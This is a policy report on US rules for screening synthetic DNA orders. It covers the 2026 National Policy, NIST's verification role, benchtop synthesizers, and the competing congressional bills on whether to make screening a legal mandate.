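Direct reporting by screeners is a more significant change. Previously a company could look into a match and contact the government only if something seemed wrong. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan, counts standardized reporting among the policy's strengths. Direct reporting should help investigators notice a suspicious order that a company has wrongly cleared. But the FBI could also receive many reports about harmless work, especially with the shorter minimum length. The reports' usefulness will depend heavily on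 reporting procedures and deadlines, which NIST still has to standardize.

### NIST's standards and tests

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, with the last in October 2027. NIST has to do much of its work well before then. It must write standards for screening and for verifying screeners, and test the screeners against them. Suppliers can then send orders to a service that has passed, and HHS can list those suppliers. A delay at NIST would leave laboratories with few approved sellers or force the government to postpone the purchasing rule.

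By early 2025, NIST's collaboration with EBRC had already produced a draft standard guide for providers. In August 2026, Mehta and Hopkins described NIST's "capability-based benchmarks" as maturing and recommended building on them, along with ISO standards and a larger US industry of independent screening companies. These benchmarks measure what a screener can detect, so companies can use different methods as long as they perform well.

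NIST will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers, testing their safeguards by acting as adversaries would. This revives the kind of testing that lapsed with Biden's order, but in a different agency. It also provides an outside check on software, which self-attestation did not.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. However, he worries that NIST may not get the funds for the large amount of work it must do in a short time. *Science* reported his comments and those of two other specialists, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes that reporting for the newspaper *China Science Daily*. The White House left the funding question open by making NIST's duties under the policy "subject to the availability of funding."

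Under the Framework, two providers with different software could reach different conclusions about the same order, and a buyer might look for the more lenient provider. Putting NIST in charge of the list and algorithm for sequences of concern reduces that problem by creating common rules, and when NIST improves them, every verified screener can improve too. But if NIST's rules don't cover a type of threat, every supplier may miss it. This risk matters most for AI-designed sequences, so NIST will need to keep testing screeners on new kinds of design rather than wait four years for the next policy review.

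### Benchtop synthesizers

The Framework would have left built-in screening to the manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers. Under the new policy, a machine may make only what a verified screener has authorized. The policy allows limited offline use, under conditions that NIST has verified, for laboratories that need to work without a network connection.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that this applies only to new machines. Many older ones are already in laboratories. 王 reports that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back.

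The Framework gave some control over older benchtop synthesizers by limiting who could buy their chemicals, but those limits didn't reveal what the buyers made. Gronvall's objection therefore applies until the older machines wear out, and it is fairly serious for a policy that treats the benchtop synthesizer as a point of control.

### Penalties and their reach

The penalties are those in Trump's 2025 order. If a laboratory knowingly buys from an unlisted seller while its university claims federal money, the university could face a False Claims Act case. An honest mistake would not normally meet that law's standard, but the grant terms separately allow the government to withdraw funding, and Trump's order does not limit this to deliberate violations. Agencies "may" impose these penalties but don't have to, so much will depend on how strictly agencies enforce them.

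With this much at stake, many universities will probably tell everyone to buy from the HHS list, whatever the funding source. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the policy to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Checking a public list is easier than judging a seller's attestation, but suppliers also contact biosafety officers, among others, about flagged orders, which are likely to increase.

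Esvelt approves of the policy overall and thinks it will make DNA harder to misuse. But he finds some of the key language vague and believes the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves room for evasion. A lower minimum would make evasion harder but cause more false alarms.

His larger concern is that the rules bind only federally funded researchers. He hopes that companies will respond by screening all of their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get the DNA. The White House shares this hope, and the policy asks agencies to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders," but Severance and Jordan found no details or enforcement to support this request. As under the Framework, a supplier with only private customers has little reason to take part.

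Gronvall raises a similar doubt about other countries, because the policy has force only in the United States. The legal obligation is limited to the United States, but foreign companies will have to qualify as Adherent Suppliers to sell to federally funded American laboratories. She also argues that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA when there are many other ways to alter an organism's DNA, some of which don't require making it from scratch.

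IFP's researchers concluded that nearly every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen involves synthetic DNA, so they would presumably give this less weight. The disagreement is partly about which threats to count. Someone who avoids synthesis has to start with an existing organism, and the select agent rules already restrict who can have the most dangerous pathogens. DNA screening would do little to stop someone from using less tightly controlled organisms. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

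A future president could also revise or revoke the policy, because it rests on an executive order, as the Framework did. NTI's analysts cite this and the gap in coverage as reasons for Congress to put screening into law.

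## Congress and the dispute over a legal mandate

Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed bills to require screening, but neither chamber has passed one. The only screening bill the House has passed would leave screening voluntary.

### The bills of 2023

In July 2023, senators introduced two bills that took opposite approaches. The Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, from John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, aimed to improve HHS's guidance. It would have required HHS to update its recommendations, which had not changed since 2010 (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2023), and, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, to seek public input on a list of sequences of concern. HHS finished revising its guidance that October anyway, without including such a list.

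Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, proposed a legal mandate in the *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023). The bill would have amended the law on select agents to require HHS to write binding rules for companies that make or distribute synthetic DNA and RNA for American customers, and for makers of synthesis equipment. HHS would have verified that each seller complied and could have charged fees for enforcement. Federal agencies and recipients of federal money would have been allowed to buy only from verified sellers.

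The bill set the minimum length for screening at the shortest piece that would allow an unambiguous analysis. This definition might have stayed useful longer than a fixed threshold of 200 or 50 nucleotides, but it gave sellers little certainty until HHS named a number. The bill also added a penalty, the loss or suspension of federal research funding, which would have little effect on sellers that receive none. The penalty clause refers to the paragraph on fees rather than the one on purchasing, apparently by mistake.

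The House version never left committee, according to the tracker Congress Docket, and both versions lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Nobody appears to have reintroduced the bill. Mehta and Hopkins list federal actions on screening up to February 2026 and record no second attempt.

### S. 3741, the Cotton–Klobuchar bill

Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department, which already enforces export controls and includes NIST, write the screening rules.

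The bill covers anyone who makes synthetic nucleic acids or synthesis machines and sells them to people in the United States, regardless of who pays for the order or where the seller is based. It does not cover sales by American companies to customers abroad. It may also exclude firms that only resell DNA, because the definition mentions resellers of equipment but not of nucleic acids.

Commerce would have one year from enactment to issue regulations. Providers would have to screen orders against a list of sequences of concern that the department maintained, and verify their customers' identity and legitimacy. The public could suggest additions, and the department could add urgent items provisionally. The department would have to review the regulations at least every two years.

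A provider can't see what a customer has bought elsewhere, so the bill calls for a shared system to detect orders split among several sellers. Commerce or an independent organization would run the system, which could receive information about possible sequences of concern while protecting customers' privacy. However, the bill requires only that screening protocols include "the ability" to submit this information, which may not oblige providers to submit it. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends making submission mandatory.

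Auditors would check that providers had properly examined orders and customers, and would test providers at random intervals. A provider that failed would have a grace period to correct the problem before losing its approved status. The Attorney General could sue a provider that broke the screening rules or gave false information. A court could order the provider to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. The bill does not specify whether those limits apply to each violation or to the whole case. If they apply to the whole case, the maximum might put a small company out of business but could be a minor expense for a large one.

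The sponsors tried to ease the burden on ordinary customers. Commerce would have to let providers offer a faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimate work. It would also have to exempt clearly harmless sequences or products from customer screening, though not from sequence screening. Providers could ask for technical help with ambiguous results.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and remains there. AIP, which tracks science legislation, listed no action after the bill's introduction and no co-sponsor besides Klobuchar.

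### The House bills and the January deadline

A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31, 2026. Its stated purpose is to "improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce," and it is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*.

NTI's Severance and Jordan describe both bills as bipartisan and want the sponsors to merge them. The merged bill they favor would cover every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, and would apply to sales abroad. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and NIST would test screening services, including with AI-designed sequences.

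A milder bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), has made the most progress. Representatives Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, sponsored it as a successor to a 2024 bill. Under the bill, NIST would research screening methods and bring together companies, universities and nonprofits to agree on best practices. The House passed it on July 20, 2026, after a short debate in which nobody spoke against it, as the Congressional Record (2026) shows. The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the Commerce Committee, according to BillTrack50.

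H.R. 3029 would authorize $5 million a year for this work from 2027 through 2031. That would only partly address the concern about NIST's budget, because the money would come from funds already authorized for the agency, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

All three bills will die if they do not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. House passage does not carry over, so supporters of H.R. 3029 would also have to start again with a new bill. Severance and Jordan hope for a merged law early in the next Congress. Even if Congress met that goal, Commerce's rules might not arrive until 2028, after the 2026 National Policy takes full effect.

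### One harmless order under four sets of rules

Suppose a startup funded only by private investors orders a 900-nucleotide gene for a laundry-detergent enzyme. The gene comes from a common soil bacterium and resembles nothing on any list of dangerous sequences.

| Rules | Who must check the order | What would probably happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 guidance | Nobody | A provider that follows HHS's advice identifies the customer and screens the sequence |
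| 2024 Framework | Nobody, since no federal money is involved | A provider that has attested for its federally funded customers screens this order too |
| 2026 National Policy | Nobody, and the startup may use a seller that is not on the HHS list | An Adherent Supplier sends the order to its verified screener, as it does for funded customers |
| S. 3741 | The provider, by law | The provider screens the sequence, and verifies the startup unless an exemption applies |

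If the startup chose a large, responsible provider, it would notice little difference among the four. The mandate affects providers that would rather not screen. Such a provider can't know the gene is harmless until it has screened the sequence, so S. 3741 exempts harmless orders from the customer check but not from sequence screening.

The startup might fare slightly worse than a university under S. 3741. A young company has little history to help it qualify for faster review, so it could wait longer if its next order produced a match. If it accepted federal funds for any purpose, the bill would also require it to buy only from compliant providers. The 2026 National Policy is narrower, applying only to recipients of life-sciences funding.

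### The case for a mandate

Supporters of a mandate argue that conditions on federal funding don't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals outside a research program. A mandate would also remove the cost advantage of not screening, at least for sales in the United States. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reports that some American companies and many foreign ones skip screening to save money.

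Test purchases have shown that voluntary compliance is uneven and that some sellers supply material that deserves closer scrutiny. Epstein and colleagues report that the IGSC called one prominent test misleading because the sellers knew the customers belonged to well-known laboratories and IGSC members had screened correctly.

A mandate could also help responsible companies. Epstein and colleagues describe a moderate position that screening is valuable mainly because it protects the industry itself. If the law defined due diligence, a company that met the standard could more easily defend itself if a customer misused its product.

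A statute would also be harder to undo than an executive order. In the gap between the Framework and its replacement, academic researchers told Epstein and colleagues they were confused about which guidelines applied, and some thought the Framework had cancelled the 2023 guidance. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress write into law both the funding condition and a process for updating it.

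People who often disagree about AI have supported a legal mandate. In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, helped organize an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. Other signers included the chief executives of the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, the Nobel-winning protein designer David Baker, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his skepticism about claims made for AI. Endy and Esvelt, who had reservations about the 2026 National Policy when it came out, also signed.

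The letter is fairly cautious about AI. The signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and base their case on the likelihood that better models will lower the knowledge barrier. They also say that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI." They want providers to keep records of orders and sequences so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed. S. 3741 does not expressly require such records, although auditors could hardly work without them.

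Some signatories have a commercial interest in a mandate. Large DNA makers already screen, so a mandate would add more to their competitors' costs than to their own. AI companies would benefit because a check at the point of sale puts much of the work on another industry. These interests don't make their argument wrong, but support from scientists and former security officials with less to gain is more persuasive.

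### Cost and the advantage of size

Companies and researchers have long worried that screening will raise prices and delay work. AEI's report on competition, written with Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that free software has made compliance much cheaper. It cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and predicts broadly similar results in the United States.

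Free screening software does little to reduce the cost of investigating flagged orders, because even a small provider with a few such orders a month needs someone qualified to judge them. The exemptions and technical assistance in S. 3741 would reduce this burden, but how much depends on which sequences Commerce decides are clearly harmless.

If compliance is easier for large companies, a mandate could also entrench them. Mehta and Hopkins support requirements, but to reduce this risk of regulatory capture, they recommend public NIST standards and a competitive market in independent screening services, so that small providers can buy a service instead of building their own. They also caution that requiring outside screening too soon could shrink the market. AEI's report argues that uniform standards would reduce the risk of capture. That is plausible as long as the standards specify results,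 because a rule that prescribed one company's method would give that company an advantage.

### Sellers abroad

Many foreign DNA sellers operate where no law requires screening, often because governments have not taken up the issue rather than because anyone opposes such a law, as Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) note in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. An American law can't stop these sellers from supplying customers in third countries.

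Congress can set conditions for selling synthetic DNA to Americans. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. Their estimate assumes that companies that screen orders from American customers will also screen orders from others, but a company could keep two standards. Some Chinese companies, including BGI, have already joined the IGSC and attested to screening.

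Enforcement is also harder abroad, because damages awarded by a US court mean little to a company with no assets in the United States. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests putting noncompliant foreign providers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, to stop Americans from dealing with them. But that list mainly restricts exports to the companies on it, so Congress would probably need to pass a separate ban on buying from them.

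Other governments may close some of the gap. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. If both the US and the EU required screening, far fewer providers could do without it.

### Aging rules and private orders

The old argument that guidance is easier to revise than law has become more pressing now that AI can design sequences. The Effective Altruism Forum post supports S. 3741 but criticizes it for assuming that dangerous sequences will look like known pathogens.

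The bill leaves the technical details to Commerce, which could change them without a new act of Congress. It also directs NIST to develop tools that predict what a sequence does. Mehta and Hopkins think standards based on what a screener can detect will stay useful longer than fixed lists. Still, writing regulations is slow, and a required review every two years doesn't guarantee timely changes.

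Confidentiality is a more immediate concern for companies. An order can reveal what a company is working on before it has a patent, and customers may not want a provider to share their orders with a competitor, a government database or the FBI. S. 3741 calls for privacy protections in the system for detecting divided orders and shields customer information submitted to that system from public-records requests. Software can also limit what anyone sees. SecureDNA, a free screening system, encrypts both the order and the database of dangerous sequences and compares them while they are encrypted.

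Those measures protect data during screening, but not the records that providers store. The open letter's proposal would require providers to keep more information about more customers, including those whose orders were not flagged. That would help investigators after an attack but also make a data breach more damaging.

### Vaccines and preparedness

Gronvall puts a higher priority on spending more on vaccines and hospitals, but she does not oppose mandates. In 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill that would have required providers to obtain state certification or face fines of up to $1,000 a day.

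Spending on screening also competes only partly with spending on preparedness, because providers and their customers would pay most of the cost of screening, while governments usually pay for preparedness. The $5 million a year in H.R. 3029 would buy very little vaccine. Congress's time is scarcer than that money, though, and a long fight over screening could delay other biosecurity legislation.

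### Who prefers to keep screening voluntary

The published debate has few named opponents of a federal mandate. This is weak evidence of agreement, because small providers that would dislike a mandate have had little reason to object publicly to bills that were not advancing. Epstein and colleagues describe unnamed critics who regard screening requirements as "largely performative." These critics argue that the oversight attached to NIH grants already keeps research laboratories safe. Their argument is reasonable for universities but does not apply to privately funded buyers, whom a mandate is meant to cover.

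Representative Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, has given the clearest defense of voluntary standards. He told the House that H.R. 3029 "does not create a new regulatory regime" and that NIST's role is to give industry tools and benchmarks. Babin did not argue against S. 3741, and a member could vote for both bills because a mandate would need the kind of standards H.R. 3029 would produce.

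Opposition has been more explicit in the states. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, testified against the 2021 bill, which its sponsors later withdrew. The group argued that screening "requires federal regulation, rather than a patchwork of state laws," so it objected to state rules more than to regulation itself. Legislators in New York and California have since introduced screening bills. The open letter encourages states to consider such laws, provided they follow existing federal and industry guidelines. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article by one of the letter's signatories, credits California for acting but warns that buyers could easily get around state rules. S. 3741 would replace voluntary federal guidance but has no clause overriding state law, so companies that want a single national standard would have to ask Congress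 to add such a clause.
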